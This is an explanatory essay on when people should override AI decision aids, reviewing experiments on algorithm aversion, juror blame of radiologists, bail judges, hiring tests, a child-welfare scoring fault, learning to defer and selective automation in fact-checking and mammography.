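*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Each participant could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, which is the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of machines made people keep decisions to themselves.

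Distrust of machines can't explain why people neglected the human agent, and on its own it predicts the opposite ranking. An experimenter who had offered only the AI would have seen people turn down a better algorithm and might have called it algorithm aversion. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that much of what looks like algorithm aversion may be a general preference for making one's own decisions, in which case campaigns to build trust in AI address the wrong problem.

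The result doesn't rule out overconfidence, since people who overrate themselves would also neglect all advisers equally. It also concerns people's average reluctance, not how they react to a particular system's errors.

People are sometimes willing to give up a decision. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* reports that most people choosing between lotteries were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised their expected winnings. Fewer would delegate to one that tried to choose as they would have. In an experiment where people weighed control against other benefits, Schaap also found that the trade-off depended on the context.

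### What jurors hold against a doctor

Fear of blame would explain unnecessary overrides if people judged a doctor more harshly for following an AI than for overruling it. Legal scholars once expected this, at least where the AI recommends something unusual. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a sample of American adults, as potential jurors. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

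In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the study's ratings, a higher number means less blame.

| Who judged | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted unusual dose | Rejected unusual dose |
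|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 Americans, 2020 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 1,202 Americans, 2023 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,358 Germans | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |

In every group, the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose was rated lowest. She had departed from both the AI and normal practice, so the low rating isn't a penalty for overriding the AI alone. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the doctor could follow either the AI or normal practice, and her choice made little or no difference to her rating. The penalty for rejecting standard advice was much smaller among Americans in 2023 than in 2020 (0.7 points instead of 1.9). Tacconelli and colleagues used only one case, about a drug dose, which may be a poor guide to judgments about a missed tumour.

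A study led by Michael Bernstein comes closer to the radiologist's problem. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 mock jurors considered lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the case description did not mention AI. Half sided with the patient if an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did if the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when told how often the AI makes mistakes. For example, when both had missed the bleeding, support for the patient fell from half to a third if jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

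The radiologist's workflow also mattered. In a later experiment by the same team, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the AI always found the bleeding and the radiologist always missed it. The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when she had also read it beforehand. A hospital that wants to protect its radiologists therefore has a reason to make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's result. But people who have already committed may be less likely to let the AI correct them, so the procedure that best protects against liability may not produce the most accurate diagnoses.

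Jurors punish radiologists for dismissing correct alarms, so fear of blame is a poor explanation for why radiologists do it. A radiologist who worried about lawsuits would recall more of the women the software flagged, including many who are healthy. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result. Agarwal and colleagues also found little sign of this fear in their chest X-ray experiment.

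### Blame for obeying the machine

Managers may apply a different standard from jurors. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli dairy where a sensor alerts the control room when a milk tank is empty, and an operator then starts the cleaning cycle. If the sensor is faulty and the tank still holds milk, the detergent ruins the milk. With 30 tanks, the operator sees about 3,900 alerts a month, one of which is false.

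The operators thought that, on their own, they could tell about 90% of the time whether a tank was empty. Even when an operator believes that a tank still holds milk, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. Ruining a tank costs about 5,000 shekels on average, and an unnecessary trip to look inside one costs 750. The operator therefore does best by obeying every alert, which leaves him with zero causal responsibility.

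The researchers asked five people at the dairy to judge three incidents. In the worst one, an operator obeyed a false alert and destroyed 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the incident had acted mostly correctly. The other four, who were the shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker, held the operator in the incident responsible for the loss. In another incident, an operator doubted a true alert and went to check, which delayed production by 15 minutes. Most of the five thought he had acted correctly, although three still held him responsible for the cost of the delay.

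An operator who paid attention to these judgments would learn to check more alerts than he should. Radiologists would learn the opposite lesson from the mock jurors. The difference may arise because observers see the case that went wrong and not the thousands in which following the machine was right. In the dairy, the memorable failure came from following the machine, whereas in the courtroom it came from overruling it.

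The dairy study had only one respondent in each job, so it is an anecdote, as Douer and colleagues acknowledge. The managers may also have been partly right, because the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier and a phone call would have saved the milk. But the operator had no particular reason to call about that alert, and calling about every alert would mean more than 140 calls a day.

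The evidence that observers misjudge supervisors is somewhat better. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) had one participant work with an automated system while another watched. The watchers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when judging the worker's responsibility. The workers were also biased, and tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system instead of their own limitations. Being in charge also seems to attract blame. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that people considered the supervisor of a supervised AI more deserving of punishment than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid blame might therefore prefer not to have the power to override.

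These experiments studied people who assign blame. None of them varied a supervisor's own exposure to blame and counted her overrides, which would be needed to show that fear of blame makes her override the AI more or less often.

### Duty and professional pride

The last of the four motives, the feeling that a responsible person ought to contribute, is the closest to what In-Mind proposes, and it fits much of the evidence. The students who rated their contribution at 2.3 out of 7 and intervened anyway acted as if they thought intervening was their part of the job. So did the students who kept taking advice from an aid that performed worse than they did. If they had only wanted control, they would have ignored the advice.

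Professional identity could strengthen this feeling. A radiologist who has spent years learning to read images may wonder what the training was for if she accepts whatever the software reports. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI, found that people who thought automation would make a task less fulfilling wanted less of it. In their own words, many wanted the AI to do most of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. This is close to the AI-as-advisor arrangement, so people may favour a set-up in which they override correct answers. However, a survey of preferences can't establish that those who want the final say misuse it.

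Watching radiologists at work can show how they explain their disagreements with AI, but it can't easily isolate the effect of professional pride. A radiologist who rejects the software's reading may have seen an earlier image or the patient's history, so either pride or expertise could lead her to override it. A field study would need cases where she had no such extra information, a reliable diagnosis for each one, and a way to vary how much the decision affected her standing as an expert.

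Professional identity is also not necessary for the effect, since students and crowdworkers override correct outputs on tasks unrelated to their careers, such as judging rectangles. If identity were a powerful cause, professionals should resist advice more than novices do, but in the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, certified baggage screeners followed the aid's advice more often than students did.

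Only the value of control has been measured separately from people's confidence in themselves, and the experiment that did so concerned handing over whole decisions. People give their own judgment too much weight when they work with a better system, but it is less certain that they do so because they overrate themselves. An experiment on fact-checking measured that overconfidence more directly. Observers blame people who work with AI, though in medicine they mainly blame those who wrongly overrule it. A felt duty to contribute is plausible, but there is no good evidence for it yet. An experiment could test it fairly cheaply by giving two groups the same system, pay and information about accuracy, and telling only one group that they can do a shift well even if they approve every output. If that group made fewer unnecessary overrides while catching as many errors, the result would support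 the explanation, and employers could reduce unnecessary overrides by telling their workers the same thing.

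## When an override improves the decision

A supervisor can reliably improve a decision by overriding the AI if she has important information that the AI lacks. If she overrides it because she wants a part in the decision, she will improve the decision only by luck. The standard example of a useful override comes from Paul Meehl, a psychologist whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and temperament to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. His doctor, who knows that he has just broken his leg, would be right to override that prediction.

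A broken leg is an unusually good reason for an override because anyone can confirm it, it makes the outcome nearly certain, and it is too rare for the formula to include. Meehl generally favored formulas and worried that clinicians who could make exceptions would make too many. Suppose a formula is right in 90% of ordinary cases, but in ten cases out of 1,000 a broken leg makes it wrong. A supervisor who overrides it in those ten cases corrects ten errors. If she also overrides it in 40 ordinary cases because she mistakenly believes there is a broken leg, she corrects about four more errors but introduces about 36 new ones.

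*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two grounds for letting judges override a rule or an algorithm. The first, which comes from Meehl, is that the case has some unusual feature. The second is that the data about the case may be wrong.

### Different mistakes, and a way to spot them

Complementarity, in which the team beats both the person and the AI alone, requires that the person and the AI make mistakes on different cases and that the person can tell which cases each gets wrong.

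Donahue and colleagues formalized the first condition in 2022, as *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explains. They divided cases into kinds and looked at the human's and the AI's error rates on each kind. In their model, the pair can't outperform both the human alone and the AI alone if one of them is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if neither one's error rate varies between kinds.

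Suppose an AI reads 95% of ordinary scans correctly but only 60% of scans that show an implant, while a radiologist reads 85% of both correctly. If one scan in ten shows an implant, the AI alone is right 91.5% of the time. If the radiologist overrules it only on scans with implants, accuracy rises to 94%, even though she is less accurate than the AI overall. She can easily tell when to overrule it because she can see the implant.

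When the kinds of case are less obvious, a natural shortcut is to let whoever is more confident decide. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this can make decisions worse even when both parties are *calibrated*. This means, for example, that of all the patients to whom a party gives a 20% chance of disease, exactly 20% have it. The table shows an invented group of 100 patients for whom both parties are calibrated. Each party answers "yes" if it puts the probability of disease above 50%.

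| Patients | Person's probability | AI's probability | Disease present? | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 20% | No | Both |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | No | Neither |
| 15 | 20% | 60% | Yes | AI |
| 15 | 60% | 20% | Yes | Person |

The person and the AI each diagnose 75 patients correctly, and they disagree about 30. In each disagreement, the one who puts the chance of disease at 20% is more confident, because that means being 80% sure the answer is "no". Following the more confident one therefore gives the wrong answer for all 30, and the pair diagnoses only 60 patients correctly. Averaging the two probabilities does no better. But somebody who had studied earlier disagreements would know that patients in this group have the disease whenever the two disagree. By answering "yes" in those cases, she would diagnose 90 correctly.

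Peng and colleagues show that any fixed rule for combining two calibrated probabilities will do worse than the less accurate party on some set of cases, unless it essentially always follows the same party. A pair can avoid this if their predictions are independent, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI, or if they learn from past cases how their two answers together relate to the outcome.

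The theorem has one exception, which is certainty. A calibrated party who gives a probability of 0% or 100% is always right, so the other can safely defer. The broken leg is an example, and it suggests an arrangement in which one party decides and the other steps in only for obvious errors. Being 95% sure isn't enough to justify an override, because the 5% of cases in which a person is wrong may be the ones in which the AI disagrees with her. Real people also feel certain about things that turn out to be false, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

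### How much there is to gain

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use a correlation to measure how much two parties' errors overlap. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the parties always fail together. They argue that once this correlation passes a threshold, no method of combining the parties' answers and confidence can beat the better party. For two parties who are each right 80% of the time, they put the threshold at about 0.8. That figure is doubtful because their formula is exact only for parties who do little better than chance, but a simpler calculation with the same correlation shows why overlapping errors matter.

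Suppose the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the person in 80.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Only the AI wrong | Only the person wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 12 |

If an AI is right in 90% of cases, a person is right in 80%, and their errors are independent, a person who always knew whom to believe would raise accuracy from 90% to 98%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, she could raise it only to 92%. She would also find it harder to tell when to override the AI, because she would be right in only two of the 14 disagreements in every 100 cases. At a correlation of about 0.67, the highest possible with these accuracies, she makes every error that the AI makes, so her overrides cannot improve accuracy.

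Guo and colleagues tested their theory on 4,000 pairings of people with image-recognition models, combining their answers by formula. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points over the better party, and pairs above it gained 0.3, which was not statistically significant. The gain also depended on how well each party's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. It was 5.8 points where the two parties differed most in this ability and 2.1 where they differed least. A person who sees the AI's answer and decides for herself may gain less than a good formula does, or more if a discussion leads to an answer that neither had given.

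### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Some of the best field evidence that human overseers can improve decisions comes from a computer fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline a tool that scores each report of suspected abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. Hotline workers then decide whether to send an investigator. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case. For some time, the fault gave the tool wrong inputs, often zeros, so the score on the screen was sometimes too high or too low.

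De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent an investigator to almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and to about 30% of the rest. If workers had just followed the displayed scores, the two rates would have been the same. Investigators accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which supports the workers' judgment.

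Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all cases with the "mandatory" label and 57% of those that should not have had it, a fairly small difference.

The tool did influence which reports the workers investigated. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but afterwards they chose more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers caught the errors because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, including entries that the fault had turned into zeros. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and those who start with it may never develop the same skill.

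This is strong evidence that people can catch a malfunction. It is less informative about whether they improve on a working tool, because the main benchmark was the score the same tool should have shown.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The investigators' decisions are also an incomplete check, because nobody investigated the families whose cases the workers had closed. Researchers call this the *selective-labels problem*, in which the decision determines whether anyone learns if it was right. A firm never learns how well a rejected applicant would have worked, and a judge never learns whether a defendant jailed until trial would have stayed out of trouble.

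Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, but a judge jails 20 of them. Of the 80 she releases, 12 miss a court date or commit a new offence, which is a misconduct rate of 15%. The algorithm's rate would have been 22% if ten of the jailed defendants had misbehaved after being released, but only 12% if none had. We can't tell from the data which would have happened. Comparing the judge with the algorithm is also unfair if she releases fewer people, since she may have a lower rate just because she is stricter.

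*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids both difficulties. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large American city, where an algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new offence. To account for how strict each judge was, it compares the judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores.

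The researchers estimated the missing outcomes using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases showed how that whole group behaved when free. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this at many risk scores to cover both stricter and more lenient judges.

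This step let the researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. If they had instead assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, the share could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

### The judges who did better

The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance, but 10% did better than the algorithm.

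The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They evidently made better use of information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to factors like race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail a low-risk defendant after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, even though that arrest was almost irrelevant to the defendant in front of them.

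A court could not identify the best judges and let only them override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. The setting may also have given the judges little chance to improve on the algorithm. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. Judges who learned more about the defendant might notice more exceptional facts that justify an override, though they might also mistake more ordinary facts for exceptional ones.

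Differences in values are a less likely explanation. The law in this city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues looked separately at missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, the firms introduced the test at 131 locations, and new employees then stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still hire against the test's recommendation, but those who did so most often ended up with worse workers than other managers with similar applicants. If they had overruled the test because they had spotted something it missed, their workers should have been better.

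This is weaker evidence than the bail study. Nobody knows how the applicants the managers passed over would have done, and managers who often overrule a test may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Staying in a job is also only part of being a good employee. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* points out that managers may have preferences that don't match the firm's interests, so some overrides may not have been attempts to predict who would stay.

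### Teams that beat both

Overseers did better in two studies from 2026. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Each team of up to three people drafted two AI agents at a time. For the questions in the table, the players agreed on an answer, saw each agent's answer, confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer.

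| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Players alone | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two agents' answers, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Players with both agents | 81.7% |

The players did better than a perfect choice between their two agents would have. They did so mostly by choosing well, since only 7.7% of final answers differed from both agents' answers. Players who relied on their own knowledge of the subject were right 92.4% of the time, while those who relied on the agents' stated confidence were right only 52.3% of the time. Players also improved with practice. When the agents disagreed, the rate at which players picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

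They still made unnecessary overrides, particularly when one agent agreed with their own wrong answer. In those cases, they failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

The study's design favoured teamwork. The question writers looked for questions on which people and AI would have different strengths, so the questions themselves partly met the first condition for complementarity. The agents' accuracy also ranged from 30% to 80%, and each could join only one team per round. People would have added much less to a team that could use the best agent for every question.

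The other study concerns a routine legal task. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask the court for a default judgment. Court staff then have to check that the company's paperwork meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that indicates whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the evidence from the files. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review real Los Angeles cases with or without it.

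Averaged over seven requirements, students alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone about 93%, and students with the assistant about 94%. Students were also 25.9% faster with the assistant than alone. Students with the assistant beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by one to three percentage points, but these differences were not statistically significant. Matching the assistant is still a good result, since the break-even ratio for an AI this accurate is about 13.

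The quotations probably explain much of it. If the assistant reports that a debtor made his last payment on a certain date, a student can open the page and see whether the date is there. That takes far less time than finding it among some 55 pages of documents, and a wrong claim may be obvious at once. However, the students had up to ten minutes per case. The court's own staff average about four, and people that rushed might stop checking.

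### Pooling answers instead of granting a veto

People can also contribute their knowledge by voting alongside the AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study led by Nikolas Zöller that used more than 2,100 written medical cases and over 40,000 diagnoses from medical professionals and five AI models. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians, but groups that mixed people and models were even more accurate. When the models failed, people often knew the right diagnosis.

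The researchers simulated these groups by combining diagnoses that people and models had given separately. No doctor saw a model's answer or could overrule it. The study is therefore good evidence that doctors and AI make different mistakes, but it doesn't show that a doctor can tell when the AI is wrong.

Pooling answers doesn't require a doctor to tell when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, two doctors each answer 75% correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of the three is right about 86% of the time. If one doctor instead works alone with the AI, can't tell when it is wrong, and overrides it with her own answer in a random half of cases, the pair is right 77.5% of the time. The vote does better because a doctor's mistake affects the result only if another voter makes the same mistake, while a doctor with the final say can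 make the decision wrong on her own.

Pooling also has drawbacks. A hospital has to pay for several opinions, and the doctors must give theirs before they see the AI's, or their errors will no longer be independent. One doctor and one AI can't form a majority, and settling their disagreements at random only gives the average of their accuracies. The Max Planck study found the largest benefits on open-ended questions with many possible answers. That makes sense, because people who get such a question wrong will often give different answers, while those who get it right all give the same one.

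### Mistakes that a person can check

When overrides worked well, the person could usually check the AI's answer against something more reliable than an impression. The law students had the quoted page, the hotline workers had the family's records, and the trivia players often knew the relevant fact. The bail judges and hiring managers were predicting what somebody would do, which no document could settle. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly note that people can see when software has mistaken a dog for a cat but are less reliable at judging which defendants will appear in court. The hotline's tool also made forecasts, but its errors came from false information about the family's past, which workers could check.

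The distinction between questions about the present and questions about the future is therefore only a rough guide to when an override helps. A tumour is either there or not when the radiologist looks at the scan, but a second look may not tell her which. She can contribute more when she knows the patient's clinical history and the AI doesn't.

Where no such check exists, feedback can still help. The trivia players could watch their agents succeed and fail over many rounds. But a bail judge never finds out which of the defendants she jailed would have done nothing wrong, so she could keep jailing the same kind of harmless defendant for years.

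## Letting the AI decide some cases and people the rest

A radiologist who can override any output has to judge whether the software is wrong on each image. *Selective automation* spares her that task on many images by letting the AI decide the cases on which it is confident and leaving the rest to people. Suppose a hospital applied this to mammograms. The software would give each image a probability of cancer, and the hospital would choose two cutoffs using past images with known outcomes. The software would clear every woman below the lower cutoff and recall every woman above the upper one, and radiologists would read the images in between. A more cautious hospital could automate only the clearances and leave every recall to a radiologist.

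Automating a case prevents both unnecessary and corrective overrides. Automation therefore raises accuracy only on cases where people would have made more unnecessary overrides than corrective ones.

### Passing on the cases that people handle better

*Learning to defer* is a way of training a model to account for how well people would do on each case, which a cutoff based on the AI's confidence doesn't do. Developers collect past cases for which they have both the right answer and the answer a person gave. One part of the model predicts the answer, and another part decides whether to keep the case or pass it to a person. During training, the model is penalized for its own mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on the cases it passes on. It learns to pass on the cases that people are more likely to get right than it is.

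The table compares the two methods on 1,000 invented scans. The AI is equally unsure about blurred scans and scans with an implant, but the radiologist is better than the AI only on the implant scans.

| Scans | AI right | Radiologist right | Who decides with a confidence cutoff | Who decides with learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clear | 97% | 85% | AI | AI |
| 100 blurred | 70% | 60% | Radiologist | AI |
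| 100 with an implant | 70% | 90% | Radiologist | Radiologist |

The AI alone reads 91.6% of these scans correctly. Giving the radiologist every scan on which the AI is less than 75% confident raises that to 92.6%. Learning to defer reaches 93.6%, because the AI keeps the blurred scans, which the radiologist reads even less accurately than the AI does. But the method needs a large record of human answers, and the record can go out of date. If trainees replace the radiologists whose answers the model learned from, it will give the trainees cases that they get wrong.

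*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) points out that research on learning to defer typically assumes that the AI may make final decisions. If people keep the final say, an AI that specialises in the cases they find hard can backfire. It will do worse on the cases people are good at, contradict them when they feel sure, and lose their trust. They may then ignore it when they need it.

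### Confidence that matches accuracy

Both methods depend on calibration. Suppose the software reports 95% confidence on 1,000 images. The hospital expects 50 errors from the software and 120 from its radiologists, so it automates those images. If the software is right on only 80% of them, it makes 200 errors. A model that learns to defer will likewise keep cases it should pass on if it overestimates its own chance of being right.

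Designers can correct a miscalibrated AI if they have a sample of cases with known answers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, did this for GPT-4o, which they used to judge whether statements were true. They sorted its raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. Designers have to recalibrate when the cases change and check their cutoffs when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one mammography system. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. A hospital that kept the same cutoff after the update would unintentionally change how it divides cases between the AI and people.

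To help people choose which cases to automate, an AI's confidence has to be calibrated and also differ between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. An AI that is right on 73% of statements and reports 73% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose which statements to automate.

### Finding the cutoffs

Agarwal and Moehring, who also worked on the chest X-ray experiment, developed a general way to choose the cutoffs with Wolitzky, and they revised the paper in August 2026. Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below, so its accuracy is whichever is larger, x or 1 − x. Let V(x) be the accuracy of a person who sees x and then decides. The rule is to automate a case if

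V(x) < max(x, 1 − x).

The table applies the rule to four values from their fact-checking experiment.

| AI's probability that the statement is true (x) | Accuracy if the AI decides | Accuracy if a person sees x and decides, V(x) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The two sides cross at about 33% and 69%, so people should decide the statements in between. A perfect reasoner would be at least as accurate as the AI at every x, because she could always copy its answer. Automation can help only because real people don't use the AI's probability well enough.

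Once researchers have measured V(x) by showing people the AI's probability on every case, they can use it to predict the results of many other arrangements without testing each one. This works if a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, and not on how the AI words it or the mix of cases that produced it. That assumption is doubtful when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence, as in the chest X-ray experiment, where radiologists seemed to count shared evidence twice. In the fact-checking data, by contrast, people's unaided judgments correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's.

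### Five ways to check facts

The experiment used statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults judged 30 statements each and saw GPT-4o's probability that each one was true. They could search the web, which GPT-4o could not, and they learned the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning $20. The researchers used the results to estimate V(x) and predict the accuracy of several policies.

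In September, they tested the predictions on about 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five policies. GPT-4o alone was right on 73.3% of statements.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
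| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

When people decided every statement with the AI as advisor, they did a little worse than the AI alone. The best policy did 2.6 percentage points better than people with the AI as advisor and 1.6 points better than full automation. It also reduced the time participants spent per statement, from about 45 seconds when they decided everything with the AI's probability to an average of 20 seconds over all statements, including the automated ones.

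The AI's advice added almost nothing when people decided only the uncertain cases. The last two policies differ by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. A probability near 50% gives people little information. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how well a statistical formula could do using both the AI's probability and people's final assessments for every statement. It reached 75.3%, barely better than simply dividing the cases between the AI and people.

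The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the measured results. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than V(x) implied, probably because statements on which GPT-4o was confident were also slightly easier for people.

### Too much faith in oneself

People can give an AI too little influence either because they underestimate it or because they overestimate their own judgment. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment mainly gave the AI too little weight, while the fact-checkers mainly gave their own judgment too much. The fact-checkers gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and themselves a weight of 1.6, whereas a perfect reasoner would use 1 for each.

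Suppose a participant starts with no idea whether a statement is true, and finds evidence that makes it twice as likely to be true as false. The AI's evidence, on its own, makes it three times as likely to be false as true. Combined correctly, the two give a 40% probability that the statement is true. With the fact-checkers' weights, which overrate her own evidence and slightly underrate the AI's, she arrives at 56% and wrongly overrides the AI. If she corrected only the weight she gives the AI, she would still be just above 50%. Correcting only the weight she gives her own evidence would bring her down to 45%, and she would accept the AI's answer.

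Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern across the experiment. They used the judgments people made without the AI to estimate how much those people's own evidence was worth, then calculated how accuracy would change if one error were removed at a time. If people stopped neglecting the AI, accuracy would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. Removing overconfidence would raise it by 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 for a perfect reasoner. A plainer sign of overconfidence was that 29% of the statements participants called definitely false were true.

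This is the best direct evidence that people override a better AI because they overrate what they add, though the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance and assumed that everyone combined evidence in the same way. They suggest, but did not test in this experiment, that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may trust advice but misjudge their own abilities. If this is right, telling amateurs how accurate the AI is will do little, and they need to learn how often they are wrong themselves. Seeing the right answer after each of 30 statements was evidently not enough to teach them this.

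Laziness mattered less. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds. But seeing the AI's probabilities lowered the estimated accuracy of participants' own evidence by only about 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated as probably false. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which people relaxed so much that a less precise AI produced better results.

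### A better AI leaves less to divide

Because V(x) describes people, the researchers could combine it with a newer AI's probabilities and predict the results without recruiting anyone. They did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, which had access to web search. The GPT-4o figures here differ slightly from those above because they come from a sample of 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
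|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability (predicted) | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases (predicted) | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people would still decide about one statement in seven, but this would add less than half a percentage point to accuracy. Most of those statements lie close to the cutoffs, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. Letting people decide every statement would lower accuracy by more than three points. This matches the widening gap In-Mind predicts, but it is a projection from how people responded to GPT-4o's probabilities in 2024.

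These figures probably understate the newer model's accuracy. The researchers checked 20 of its supposed errors and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. However, the model tended to round its probabilities, which makes it harder to pick out the cases where a person could help.

### Who reads which mammogram

Mammography screening suits dividing work between AI and radiologists, since most examinations are normal and two radiologists often read each one. Three large European studies have divided the work in different ways. In all three, radiologists kept every decision to recall a woman, so none tested full selective automation.

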